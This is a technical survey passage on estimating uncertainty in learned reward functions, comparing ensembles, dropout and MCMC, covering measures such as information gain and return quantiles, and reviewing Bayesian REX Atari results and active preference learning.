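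Le Folgoc and colleagues interpret dropout differently. In their reading, each unit has a prior probability 1 − p of being relevant. Bayesian inference would update that probability using the data, but dropout keeps drawing masks from the prior. In the two-feature example with w1 = 1.39, the ten labels are about seven times as probable if x1 matters as if it does not. The probability that x1 matters should therefore rise from 50% to 87%, and after 1,000 labels it should be practically 100%. Ordinary dropout leaves it at 50%. Concrete Dropout does update it, but with one rate for the whole layer. Separate rates would be 0.15 for x1 and 0.5 for x2, because the ten labels provide evidence about x1 but none about x2. The shared rate is 0.30, which is too high for x1 and too low for x2.

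## Turning sampled reward functions into a measure of uncertainty

Ensembles, bootstrapping and dropout all return a set of K reward functions. Anyone who wants to rank comparisons by uncertainty, or judge whether a policy is safe to use, has to reduce that set to a number, and the result depends heavily on how they do it. The simplest choice is the standard deviation of the K rewards for one answer, but this can suggest serious doubt even when the members agree on which answer is better and by how much. Suppose one member assigns rewards of 3 and 1 to two answers to a question, and another assigns them 8 and 6. Each answer's reward has a standard deviation of 3.5, yet both members put the first answer ahead by 2, so with β = 1 both predict that a labeller will prefer it 88% of the time.

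### Making the members comparable

The gap of 5 between the two members is the constant that comparisons cannot reveal. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that this constant can differ from question to question, which makes the median or minimum across members meaningless. Suppose one member gives two answers rewards of 3 and 1, and the other gives them 6 and 8. The minimum is 3 for the first answer and 1 for the second, so the first wins. Subtracting 10 from both of the second member's rewards changes none of its predictions, but the minimums become −4 and −2, so the second answer wins. In both cases, the member with the lower constant alone determines the winner. The mean avoids this problem because a constant added to one member's rewards shifts both answers' averages equally.

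Centring takes each member's average reward over the answers to a question and subtracts it from that member's reward for each answer. In the opening example, both members' rewards become 1 and −1, so the spread between members disappears. Eisenstein and colleagues centred rewards during training with the penalty on r(y⁺) + r(y⁻), which *RewardUQ* later adopted. The penalty acts only on the training questions, so offsets between members can return on new ones. Centring after training avoids this, but an answer's error bar then depends on which other answers are included in the average. With only two answers, each member's centred rewards are plus and minus half the difference between its original rewards, so both answers always get the same error bar.

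Centring also hides uncertainty about how good the answers to a question are overall. The constants that cancel when comparing answers to the same question do affect comparisons between answers to different questions (*Poolwise*, 2026). After centring, every member gives every question the same average reward, and their agreement looks like certainty even though the labels contain no information about the average. Reward models trained on ratings of single answers do learn the overall level, so centring their rewards would discard real disagreement.

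Brown, Goo and colleagues divided each member's rewards by their standard deviation before averaging, which removes differences in scale between members. This makes sense if the scale is arbitrary. But when β is fixed at 1, the scale determines how strong the predicted preferences are. A reward difference of 0.2 predicts a 55% preference and a difference of 4 predicts 98%, yet two members with these differences can look identical after the division. If x1 were the only feature in the two-feature example, the division would turn every positive w1 into the same number and erase nearly all of the posterior's spread. Dividing also magnifies the noise of a member that has learned almost nothing and gives everything about the same reward.

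When comparing two answers, the most direct way to remove the offset is to compute the reward difference under each member and measure the spread of the differences. The offset then cancels exactly, even on new questions. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, used this to check whether offsets explained the disagreement in a real ensemble, which had ten linear heads on one frozen language model. The variance of a single answer's reward across heads averaged more than 4 on each of four test sets. The reward differences also varied substantially, so offsets explained at most part of the disagreement. The heads could still have agreed on most preferences, because their reward scales may have differed. For example, differences of 2 and 6 have a variance of 8 but imply the same choice.

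The equivalent for a policy is to subtract the return of a baseline policy. This has to be done under each ensemble member before summarizing across members. Suppose a new policy has a return of 10 under one member and 0 under another, while the baseline has returns of 0 and 10. Both policies have a lowest return of 0, so they look equally safe, but the new policy is worse than the baseline by 10 under the second member.

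| Remedy | What it removes | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Centring on each question | Offsets | Doubt about the overall level; which answer is the uncertain one |
| Dividing by each member's standard deviation | Differences in scale | Disagreement about how strong a preference is |
| Subtracting a baseline policy's return | Offsets, if episodes have equal length | Flaws that both policies share |
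| Measuring spread in reward differences | Offsets | Doubt about the overall level |

### Measures for a comparison

Let Δ_k be the reward difference between two options under member k, and let q_k = σ(Δ_k) be the resulting probability that a labeller prefers the first. Besides the standard deviation of Δ_k across members, three other measures of uncertainty are common.

The variance of the predicted probability is the average of (q_k − q̄)², where q̄ is the mean of the q_k. Vote disagreement ignores the strength of the preferences. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, define it as p(1 − p), where p is the share of members that give the first option the higher reward. Information gain is

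H(q̄) − (1/K) Σ_k H(q_k), with H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

H is the entropy of a label in bits, which is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term is the total uncertainty about the label. The second is the average uncertainty that would remain if one knew which member was right. Their difference is the information a label is expected to give about the reward function.

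Information gain therefore separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. If every member predicts 0.5, both terms are 1 bit and the gain is zero, because a label would be pure noise. If half the members predict 0.05 and half 0.95, the average is still 0.5, but each member's own entropy is only 0.29 bits, so the gain is 0.71 bits. *RewardUQ* gives the matching decomposition for variance:

q̄(1 − q̄) = average of (q_k − q̄)² + average of q_k(1 − q_k).

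The left side is the total variance of the label. On the right, the variance of the predicted probability is the epistemic part, and the remaining term is label noise.

| Members' predictions | Standard deviation of Δ | Variance of probability | Vote disagreement | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half 0.05, half 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Half 0.49, half 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.0001 | 0.25 | 0.0003 |
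| Half 0.982, half 0.99995 | 3.00 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.009 |

The measures disagree in the last two rows. In the second-to-last row, members split between 0.49 and 0.51, so vote disagreement is at its maximum, although a label would reveal almost nothing. In the last row, the reward differences are 4 and 10. Their standard deviation is the largest in the table, but all the members expect the same label.

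If labellers never erred, every q_k would be 0 or 1 and the variance of the probability would equal vote disagreement. Vote disagreement therefore suits a simulated labeller who always picks the option with the higher true reward better than it suits real people. It can also mislead with dropout. In the two-feature example with a dropout rate of 0.5, half the samples have w1 = 0, so they give equal rewards to two options that differ only in x1. Shin and colleagues' definition counts ties against the first option, so vote disagreement is at its maximum of 0.25 even after 1,000 labels, although no sample favours the option with the smaller x1. The information gain for the same two options is 0.07 bits.

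Variance and information gain usually rank comparisons similarly. When the members' predictions are close together, the gain is approximately the variance divided by 1.39·q̄(1 − q̄), where q̄ is the average prediction. The same variance therefore gives about five times as much information gain when q̄ is 0.95 as when it is 0.5.

None of these measures depends on what the reward function will be used for. For example, a label showing which of two terrible options is worse may provide a lot of information about the reward function without changing which policy is best.

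### A low quantile of a policy's return

Brown, Coleman and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about a reward model's outputs from uncertainty about how well a policy performs. For the second, they look for a lower bound that the policy's true performance will meet with a chosen probability, such as 95%. To estimate a 95% bound, they compute the policy's return under each reward function sampled from the posterior and take the 5th percentile of those returns.

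The method grew out of earlier work by Brown and Niekum, who bounded the policy's loss instead. The loss under a sampled reward function is the return of the best policy for that function minus the return of the policy in question. They take a high quantile of the sampled losses, known in finance as value at risk. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the same bound to choose what to ask a demonstrator.

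A simpler bound is the worst loss under any permitted reward function. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, and the absolute values of the weights sum to one, the worst case puts all the weight on the feature whose expected total differs most between the demonstrator and the policy. Brown and Niekum use this bound as a comparison, but object that such a reward function may be extremely unlikely given the demonstrations. A quantile over the posterior avoids this problem because reward functions with almost no posterior probability barely affect it.

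Losses take more computation than returns because they require finding the optimal policy for each sampled reward function. If the reward is linear, the policy's expected feature totals can be calculated once, and its return under each sampled reward function is then a weighted sum of those totals. Brown, Coleman and colleagues drew 100,000 reward functions in five minutes on a laptop.

A loss of 3 means little when the scale of the reward is arbitrary. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore divide it by the loss of a policy that acts at random:

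normalised loss = (V* − V_π) / (V* − V_random),

where V* is the best possible return under the sampled reward function, and V_π and V_random are the returns of the two policies. The best policy scores 0 and the random one scores 1. Both the constant and the scale cancel, but so do the stakes: losing 1 point out of 10 counts the same as losing 100 out of 1,000.

Their other measure, percentage improvement over a baseline policy, is less robust because it divides by the baseline's return. Going from 10 to 12 is a 20% improvement, but if a constant adds 90 to both returns, the improvement is only 2%. If the baseline's return is −10 and the new policy's is −8, the formula gives −20%, so the better policy appears worse.

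### What a handful of samples can show

Five members are far too few to estimate a 5% quantile. In Trinh and colleagues' calculation, each sampled loss has probability α of falling below the α-quantile, so the number that fall below it follows a binomial distribution, and the largest of K losses exceeds the quantile with probability 1 − αᴷ. For α = 0.95, this probability is only 23% with five members and 64% with 20. Raising it to 95% takes 59 members for the 95% quantile and 299 for the 99% quantile. With five members, Brown and Niekum's formula for which sorted loss to use gives the sixth, but there are only five. At 95% confidence, five members can bound the 55% quantile at most, which is barely above the median.

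Assuming that the returns follow a normal distribution helps only a little. The 5% quantile of a known normal distribution lies 1.64 standard deviations below the mean. If we have to estimate both the mean and the standard deviation from five samples, a lower bound on that quantile with 95% confidence lies about 4.2 sample standard deviations below the sample mean. The assumption also fails if the ensemble members split into two groups with different returns.

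Dropout makes 59 samples easy to get, but using more masks only makes the estimate of the dropout distribution's quantile more precise, and that quantile may differ from the posterior's. Successive MCMC samples are correlated, so a long chain is equivalent to fewer independent samples than it contains.

The measures for comparisons need fewer samples, but they are still less accurate with small ensembles. With five members, vote disagreement can only be 0, 0.16 or 0.24, so many comparisons in a pool of thousands will tie. If 80% of the posterior favours one option, five independent members will still all vote the same way about a third of the time. Information gain is continuous, but small samples bias it downwards. When the posterior is split evenly between preference probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95, five members give an average of 0.58 bits instead of 0.71. In one case out of 16, all five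 fall on the same side and the estimate is zero.

Shin and colleagues varied the ensemble size in a simulated hopping robot task, using the ensemble to choose which comparisons to label. With vote disagreement, the final policy scored 1,025 with three members, 1,116 with seven and 1,100 with fourteen. With information gain, the scores were 1,089, 1,092 and 1,129. This fits the expectation that a small ensemble harms vote disagreement more than information gain, but the evidence is weak because each result summarises only three runs. A policy trained on a constant reward also scored 1,193 in the same task, so the learned reward had little influence on the score.

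### Why error bars on single inputs are not enough

A mean and a standard deviation for each answer do not determine the uncertainty of a comparison. If the two rewards have standard deviations s and s′ and correlation ρ, the variance of their difference is

s² + s′² − 2ρss′.

In the opening example, s and s′ are both 3.5 and ρ is 1, so the variance of the difference is zero. The standard deviation of the difference would be about 5 if ρ were 0 and 7 if ρ were −1.

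*RewardUQ* calculates its bounds on preference probabilities from separate error bars for the two rewards. The upper bound combines the highest plausible reward for one answer with the lowest for the other, and the lower bound does the reverse. With error bars of one standard deviation, the opening example gives a range from 0.6% to 99.99%, although both members predict 88%. This amounts to assuming that ρ = −1, which is correct if centring works perfectly on the pair, because the two rewards are then exact opposites. The centring penalty therefore helps make the assumption hold, as well as removing an offset, but an answer that appears in several comparisons usually cannot be centred in all of them.

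The same issue arises with policies. Banerjee and colleagues write the change from a baseline policy as a vector d, which lists how much more or less probable each answer becomes. The variance of the change in expected reward is dᵀΣd, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the rewards. They assume that errors in different rewards are independent, so Σ has variances on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Suppose the baseline chooses each answer in the opening example half the time, and a new policy chooses the first 90% of the time. Expected reward rises by 0.8 under both members, so the true spread is zero, but the diagonal matrix gives a standard deviation of 2.0. The full matrix would remove the offset, because the entries of d for one question always sum to zero.

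Sampling rewards independently can also make the uncertainty too small, for example when each frame of a long trajectory gets its own dropout mask. The simplest safeguard is to store all K rewards for every input, add or subtract them within each member, and then compute the spread across members.

Joint uncertainty also matters for choosing a batch of comparisons. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) observe in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* that scoring comparisons one at a time leads to redundant batches. In the earlier example, two comparisons that vary only x2 each have an information gain of 0.33 bits, but together they provide 0.55 bits instead of 0.67 because both concern w2. The overlap grows with every similar comparison in the batch. Calculating the joint information gain exactly would require considering every combination of labels,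 about a million for a batch of 20.

A small ensemble also limits the joint distribution. Five members can differ from their mean in at most four independent directions, however many inputs there are. So for any six answers to a question, there is always a way to shift probability between them that changes the expected reward by the same amount under all five members, even if the members disagree about every answer. The estimated uncertainty about that change is zero only because the ensemble is so small.

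## Tests on reward functions learned from demonstrations

Training five reward models on comparisons takes five rounds of supervised learning, but learning five from demonstrations may require five reinforcement learning runs in addition. This is because how well a reward function fits the demonstrations depends on how an agent optimizing it would behave.

### A reinforcement learning run for every member

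Many neural methods for inverse reinforcement learning use the maximum-entropy model, in which a trajectory τ has probability exp(R(τ))/Z, where Z adds up exp(R) over all possible trajectories. The gradient of the average log-likelihood is

(average of ∇R(τ) over the demonstrations) − (average of ∇R(τ) over trajectories from the model).

The first average needs only the data, but the second needs a policy fitted to the current reward function, which changes with every update. Adversarial methods reduce the work by training a policy network alongside the reward function. Balakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization* that these methods return a single reward function. Building an ensemble would mean repeating the whole procedure for each member.

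Oh and Iyengar trained one policy shared by all ten of their bootstrapped reward heads. In each iteration, they picked a head, added trajectories from the policy to a common pool, updated the head, and then trained the policy on that head's reward. Most of the pool came from versions of the policy trained on other heads' rewards, so they weighted each trajectory by exp(R(τ))/q(τ), where q(τ) is the probability that the policy would generate it. The weights can't compensate for trajectories missing from the pool, so some of the disagreement between heads may come from poor sampling rather than uncertainty about what the demonstrator wanted.

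In the test on unusual journeys, raising an alarm only when the heads agreed gave higher precision and slightly lower recall. Recall could not have risen, because the extra condition can only cancel alarms. The result suggests that the spread between heads carries some information, but without a reference posterior, the test could not show whether the spread was the right size.

The imitation method IQ-Learn also avoids the inner loop, by learning Q values directly from demonstrations. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues included an ensemble of IQ-Learn models among the baselines for their variational method, QVIRL, to see whether ensembling alone would help as much. In a simulated lunar landing and a highway-driving task, QVIRL reached expert-level returns with fewer demonstrations than the baselines, although all of them eventually reached that level. These tests measure performance, and an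 ensemble can perform well even when the spread of its predictions is too wide or too narrow.

Ranking the demonstrations removes the inner loop. T-REX, the method of Brown, Goo and colleagues, trains a reward model to give higher-ranked trajectories higher returns, which is a classification problem that needs no policy. Reinforcement learning runs only once, at the end. With 12 ranked demonstrations per game, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games. In a simulated hopping task, it tolerated errors in about 15% of the pairwise rankings. Removing the inner loop made it practical to train ensembles, and the main comparison of ensembles, dropout and MCMC builds on T-REX.

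### Separate regions of good fit

An approximation that explores only around one good reward function will be overconfident if other reward functions fit the demonstrations equally well. Balakrishnan and colleagues searched for such alternatives with Bayesian optimisation, which suits functions that are slow to evaluate. They minimised the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrations, and each evaluation required solving for a policy. The method fits a Gaussian process to the values found so far and next evaluates the reward function with the largest expected improvement.

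Standard Gaussian processes assume that nearby parameters give similar values, but equivalent reward functions can have very different parameters. Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore describe each reward function by numbers of the form

ρ(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / [exp(R(τ)) + Σ exp(R(τ′))],

one for each demonstration τ, where the sum runs over random trajectories τ′ with the same start and length. An added constant cancels, and so does potential-based shaping if the trajectories are long enough.

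The search found several disconnected regions of good fit in a task where a robot arm reaches for a target, and more than one in a maze task. For route choices on a Swedish road network, the reward functions that fit well formed bands, along which the trade-off between travel time and left turns stayed right. In the road network and a small gridworld, Ramachandran and Amir's MCMC method put high probability near the true reward function but missed other regions that fit equally well. MCMC is guaranteed to visit every region eventually, but a chain that takes small steps can stay in one region for the whole run.

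Ensembles have an advantage here because members that start from different points can end up in different regions. However, the share of members in each region may not match that region's posterior probability. Bootstrapping adds some spread within each region. Dropout on one trained network varies a single solution, and a normal approximation has only one peak. These differences matter little if the regions contain equivalent reward functions, and the bands on the road network may partly reflect the arbitrary scale of the reward. These problems also had only two or three reward parameters, so they are weak evidence of how many regions a neural network's posterior has.

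In the robot arm task, a method that kept only the best-fitting candidate and no alternatives would have chosen the worse reward function. An early candidate rewarded the arm only for getting close to the target. A later one fitted the demonstrations better but gave the reward anywhere within a large sphere, and the success rate of the resulting policies fell.

### Three posteriors for five Atari games

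Brown, Coleman and colleagues developed Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX), which extends T-REX to infer a full posterior over the last layer's weights. On Atari, Bayesian REX draws 100,000 samples in five minutes, while they estimate that standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning would take more than ten hours on a graphics processor to draw one.

In tests on 100 small gridworlds where both methods are feasible, using rankings in place of the usual likelihood sometimes worsened performance. With 20 demonstrations each, Bayesian REX lost 0.006 in return when learning from ranked random behaviour, and standard Bayesian inference lost 0.009 when learning from optimal behaviour. With two demonstrations, Bayesian REX lost 1.779, because two ranked trajectories provide only one comparison, while standard inference lost 0.044. Standard inference also did better when all the demonstrations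 were optimal and Bayesian REX created its rankings by placing random behaviour below them.

The appendix compares Bayesian REX with an ensemble and with Monte Carlo dropout on five Atari games. All three learned from 12 ranked demonstrations per game, with the score hidden.

- **MCMC.** The frozen layers produce 64 features. They were trained on the rankings and on four other tasks, such as predicting which action came between two frames. The chain ran for 200,000 steps. Dropping the first 5,000 and keeping every twentieth leaves about 9,750 reward functions.
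- **Ensemble.** Five complete T-REX networks had different random seeds and different snippets of the demonstrations. Every network drew on the same 12 demonstrations, so this is closer to a plain ensemble than to a bootstrap.
- **Dropout.** One network learned from full trajectories, with a dropout rate of 0.5 on the last layer and one mask per comparison. Fifty masks then gave 50 reward functions.

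Brown, Coleman and colleagues first trained game-playing agents on the learned rewards. The table gives the agents' average true scores over 30 games, along with the published scores of a single T-REX network.

| Game | Best demonstration | Single T-REX network | MCMC, mean reward | MCMC, most probable reward | Ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 5,505 | 5,870 | 5,925 | 7,243 |
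| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 391 | 393 | 254 | 53 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 488 | 135 | 282 | 112 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 735 | 606 | 0 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,119 | 961 | 1,165 | 388 |

The paper prints the two MCMC columns once in the main text and twice in the appendix, where their labels are swapped. The labels above follow the main text. A separate evaluation in Enduro supports that choice, because the agent trained on the mean reward scored 497 and the one trained on the most probable reward scored 134. With the labels swapped, averaging over the posterior would appear to hurt performance there.

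MCMC was the most consistent of the three methods. Its agents beat the best demonstration in every game, as did the agents trained with a single T-REX network, while the ensemble and dropout agents each failed to do so in at least one. Dropout had the highest score in Beam Rider and the lowest in three of the other games, tying with the ensemble at zero in Seaquest. The ensemble's zero is odd because a single network of the same kind scored 747, but that was the best of three training runs, and Brown, Coleman and colleagues report no repeated runs for the other methods. The scores are also weak evidence about the quality of the uncertainty estimates, because each agent maximised a single reward function and never used the spread of predicted rewards.

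### Lower bounds on the return

The second test does use the spread. Policies A, B, C and D are successive stages of an agent trained on the true score, so their true scores rise from A to D in every game. A fifth policy does nothing and always scores zero. In some games it survives until the emulator stops at 99,994 steps, so it is a good test of whether a reward function merely rewards survival. For each policy, the table gives the 5th percentile of the predicted returns. The units differ between methods, so only the order within a row matters.

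| Game | Method | A | B | C | D | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | MCMC | 7.9 | 11.9 | 24.9 | 31.5 | −1,557 |
| | Ensemble | −120 | −64 | −174 | −304 | −5,644 |
| | Dropout | −1.5 | 2.3 | 8.3 | 11.0 | −3,386 |
| Breakout | MCMC | 0.5 | 3.7 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 1.0 |
| | Ensemble | −506 | −1,509 | −1,781 | −2,140 | −95,987 |
| | Dropout | 5.2 | 17.7 | 24.1 | 28.5 | 3,912 |
| Enduro | MCMC | 48 | 52 | 136 | 193 | −32 |
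| | Ensemble | −138 | −157 | 232 | 270 | −3,876 |
| | Dropout | 398 | 401 | 409 | 422 | 850 |
| Seaquest | MCMC | 10.8 | 24.1 | 25.4 | 25.3 | 843 |
| | Ensemble | −321 | −889 | −784 | −837 | −28,210 |
| | Dropout | 50 | 195 | 213 | 214 | 10,479 |
| Space Invaders | MCMC | 20.6 | 48.7 | 63.6 | 63.8 | 3.8 |
| | Ensemble | −137 | −48 | −6 | 9 | −312 |
| | Dropout | 0.8 | 8.8 | 9.8 | 15.6 | −8.6 |

Dropout orders A to D correctly in all five games but ranks the idle policy above all of them in Breakout, Enduro and Seaquest. The ensemble ranks the idle policy last in every game but orders A to D correctly only in Space Invaders, and it reverses them completely in Breakout. MCMC orders A to D correctly except for C and D in Seaquest, which have almost the same true score. It ranks the idle policy slightly above A in Breakout and far above all four in Seaquest.

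A low bound for the idle policy is evidence of a useful uncertainty estimate only if the average prediction ranked that policy too high and the bound corrected the error. The ensemble's average already ranked the idle policy last in every game, so its success there didn't depend on its spread. MCMC's average ranked the idle policy above policies A to D in three games. The bound corrected this fully in Beam Rider, partly in Breakout and not at all in Seaquest. Dropout's average had the same error in four games, and the bound corrected it only in Beam Rider.

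MCMC failed in Seaquest because the posterior had learned to reward survival. Dividing the average predicted returns by the length of the games gives between 0.023 and 0.025 per step for all five policies, including the idle one, which survived 44 times as long as D. The original demonstrations contained nothing like the idle policy's play. Adding one idle segment of 3,000 steps to them, ranked last, lowered the idle policy's bound from 843 to −578.

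A good policy can also have a low bound. In Breakout, the agent trained on the most probable reward scored 401, but its bound was −370, well below the idle policy's. The best demonstration had scored only 32, so the rankings gave no evidence about whether hitting the upper rows of bricks was good. Brown, Coleman and colleagues then added one game from this agent, ranked first, and one from the idle policy, ranked last. The agent's bound was then 289 and the idle policy's was −13.5. The original low bound was a correct sign that the agent's policy was unlike the demonstrations, but a person had to judge whether the difference was an improvement.

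### What else differed between the methods

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the uncertainty method, because several other things changed with it. For example, the features for MCMC were trained with the four extra training tasks, and those for dropout were not. The same paper also ran MCMC on features trained only on the rankings. The agents then scored about 400 in Breakout, 475 in Enduro, 670 in Seaquest and at least 1,395 in Space Invaders, far above dropout in all four. The extra tasks therefore don't explain dropout's low scores, although differences in how the demonstrations were presented during training still might. Dropout trained on full trajectories, while in every game but Enduro the MCMC features came from snippets of 50 to 100 steps.

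Game length matters even more for the bounds. T-REX compares snippets of equal length, so adding a constant to every step's reward does not change how well the reward fits the labels. Over 99,994 steps, a constant of −0.2 adds up to about −20,000, which is roughly the return the ensemble predicts for the idle policy in Seaquest. The ensemble may have rejected the idle policy in the longest games because of this arbitrary offset. Subtracting each member's average return for policy A, as Brown, Coleman and colleagues did, removes the offset only when the games being compared have equal length. In Breakout, the idle games lasted 7,000 steps for MCMC and 99,994 for the other two methods. Dropout's reward per step was high enough to put the idle policy first at either length.

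Enduro is the fairest test because the idle policy and policy A both last about 3,322 steps. MCMC and the ensemble rate the idle policy below A, but dropout gives it a bound twice as high as A's. Longer episodes therefore can't explain dropout's error in this game.

Brown, Coleman and colleagues saw directly that game length affected the MCMC bound when one of them played Space Invaders in different styles. Hiding behind a barrier scored 0 points, yet it got a higher bound than shooting at every other column of aliens, which scored 315 but ended sooner. When they cut all the games to 600 steps, the three highest-scoring styles also had the three highest bounds.

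The methods also normalise rewards differently. MCMC fixes the length of the weight vector at one and excludes any weights that give the worst demonstration a negative return. This rules out reward functions that penalise every step, which would give a long idle game a low return. The other two methods have no such constraint.

The 5th percentile also means different things for MCMC and the ensemble. For MCMC, Brown, Coleman and colleagues averaged the features over 100 games before applying the sampled weights, so the bound reflects only uncertainty about the reward. The ensemble's bound also reflects variation between individual games. Policy A's average return is zero under every ensemble member by construction, so its bound would be zero without this variation, but in Beam Rider it is −120. The ensemble's average returns rank policies A to D correctly in that game, and only the bound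 puts D below A. In Breakout and Seaquest, the averages are out of order too.

Finally, the methods differ in sample size. The ensemble's five reward functions are too few to estimate a 5th percentile, however many games each one scores. If the members' returns are far apart and are pooled, the percentile falls among the returns from the member that assigns the lowest ones. Dropout with 50 masks and MCMC with thousands of samples avoid this problem. A cleaner experiment would fit all three methods to the same frozen features and compare equal numbers of reward functions on games of equal length.

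Brown, Coleman and colleagues conclude that dropout "appears to work sometimes in practice" and cite the proof that its distribution need not concentrate. Their results support that caution. They also support last-layer MCMC as a practical choice, provided that, as they note, the features are good, the rankings are accurate and the chain mixes quickly. Mixing should be easier than in the problems of Balakrishnan and colleagues, because for a linear reward the likelihood of the rankings has no separate peaks, except any created by fixing the length of the weight vector. Last-layer MCMC still cannot find alternative explanations that need different features.

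### MCMC and its successors

MCMC without rankings has become much faster since then. ValueWalk, by Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, samples Q values and derives the rewards from them. It gave the same posterior as PolicyWalk on a nine-square grid. The table shows the seconds of computing per effective sample, which is the amount of correlated output equivalent to one independent draw.

| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
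|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.0 | 246 |
| PolicyWalk with gradients | 0.80 | 4.2 | 18.4 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The method in the middle row is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the gradient of the posterior to make longer moves. At 144 states it accounts for a thirteenfold gain, and working with Q values multiplies that gain by another 24.

ValueWalk also handles continuous states. On three standard control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, it reached expert level with fewer demonstrations than AVRIL, an earlier variational method. However, it took 2 to 19 hours, compared with 1 to 5 minutes for AVRIL.

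A simpler approximation would miss two features of the posterior in the small grid. The expert always walks to an exit worth 10 points and avoids a square worth −30. The posterior allows the exit's reward to be positive or slightly negative, because someone who heads for an exit may be seeking a reward or escaping penalties elsewhere. The exit's reward can only be negative if the rewards of other squares are negative too, and separate error bars for each square would hide this connection. The posterior for the dangerous square is also strongly skewed, which a normal distribution cannot represent.

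Researchers still use MCMC when the problem is small enough. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) runs PolicyWalk or ValueWalk from scratch after every new demonstration, because AVRIL's uncertainty estimates proved too unreliable for choosing queries. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to gradient steps so that the successive weights approximate posterior samples. One of its two methods first infers a posterior over the policies of several interacting agents, then works out the rewards.

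Researchers also use MCMC as the reference for testing faster methods. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues drew 5,000 ValueWalk samples in each of 100 random gridworlds with 64 squares and five short demonstrations. A well-calibrated 90% interval should contain the true reward in 90% of the squares. ValueWalk's intervals contained it in 89% of the squares, QVIRL's in 90% and AVRIL's in only 52%. AVRIL learns a single set of Q values and ties the rewards to it, so it leaves out most of the uncertainty about the best policy. QVIRL keeps that uncertainty in its joint distribution over Q values.

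QVIRL was less accurate in the tails of the posterior, which matter most for safety. Bajgar and colleagues trained cautious policies to maximise the average return over the worst tenth of the posterior, on a scale where 100 is the best possible return under the true reward. When they evaluated the policies on the ValueWalk samples, the one based on ValueWalk scored 62 and the one based on QVIRL scored 50. The policy that was best under the true reward scored −4, because the demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 squares and this policy did not avoid the rest. As in Breakout, a correct posterior can give a low score to an excellent policy.

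QVIRL fits its posterior only at states in its training data. Bajgar and colleagues therefore recommend adding states the expert did not visit, for example from the learner's own attempts, so that the prior has an effect there. With 20 demonstrations per game and raw pixels as input, QVIRL scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, close to IQ-Learn's 20.0 and 740. No MCMC reference exists at that scale, so QVIRL's calibration has been checked only on the gridworlds.

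## Tests on choosing which comparisons to ask for

Researchers can test an uncertainty estimate without an MCMC reference by using it to choose which comparisons to label. If the estimate shows where the reward model lacks data, labels on the chosen comparisons should improve the model more than labels on random ones. Choosing comparisons this way is called active learning, and researchers have tried it mostly on simulated robots and games.

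### The active-learning loop

Most experiments follow the same steps.

1. Train the reward models on a few randomly chosen comparisons.
2. Draw many candidate pairs of short clips, either from recorded behaviour or from an agent that is still learning.
3. Score each pair with a selection rule, such as vote disagreement or information gain.
4. Get labels for the pairs with the highest scores.
5. Retrain, and go back to step 2 until the label budget runs out.

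The labeller is usually a program that knows the true reward and prefers the clip with the higher total. Researchers then need no human labels and can measure exactly how good the final policy is.

The success of active learning depends on both the uncertainty estimate and the selection rule. In the two-feature example, an ensemble trained with weight decay has no spread in w2, so no rule based on its spread would select queries about x2. A poor rule can also fail with a sound posterior, for example by favouring pairs whose winner is already clear. When active learning fails to beat random queries, either the estimate or the rule may be the cause. Even when it succeeds, the spread may be the wrong size, because standard deviations that are all ten times too small still rank the pairs in the same order.

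The random baseline needs the same kind of reward model as the active version. Otherwise, a model that learns more from the same labels will make its method of choosing comparisons look better than it is.

### The ensemble of 2017

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) brought this loop to deep reinforcement learning in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Their results are now mainly of historical interest, but later studies copied much of their design. They trained three reward networks on bootstrap samples of the data, normalised each network's output separately and averaged the results. For each network, they held out about 37% of the data for validation and tuned the weight penalty to keep the validation loss 10–50% above the training loss.

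"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" chose queries by drawing ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed, having each of three networks predict which clip a person would prefer, and keeping the pairs whose predictions had the highest variance. If the predictions are counted as votes, the variance is 0 when the networks agree and 2/9 when they split. If more than a tenth of the candidate pairs split the vote, the choice among those pairs is arbitrary because they all have the same variance.

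Christiano and colleagues ran two ablations to separate the effect of choosing queries from the effect of averaging over an ensemble. The first kept the ensemble but asked random queries, so comparing it with the full method shows the effect of the selection rule. The second used a single network with random queries, so comparing it with the first shows the effect of averaging. The simulated robot tests used 700 error-free labels and five runs per task, and the Atari tests used 5,500 labels and three runs. Christiano and colleagues reported that the selection rule made performance worse in some tasks. They called the rule a crude approximation and thought that queries should ideally depend on the expected value of the information.

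Collecting labels throughout training mattered a great deal, however. With labels from only the start of training, a Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. Choosing queries well could also save little money, because 5,000 labels cost an estimated $36 in human time at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing.

### Ensembles against dropout on 16 datasets

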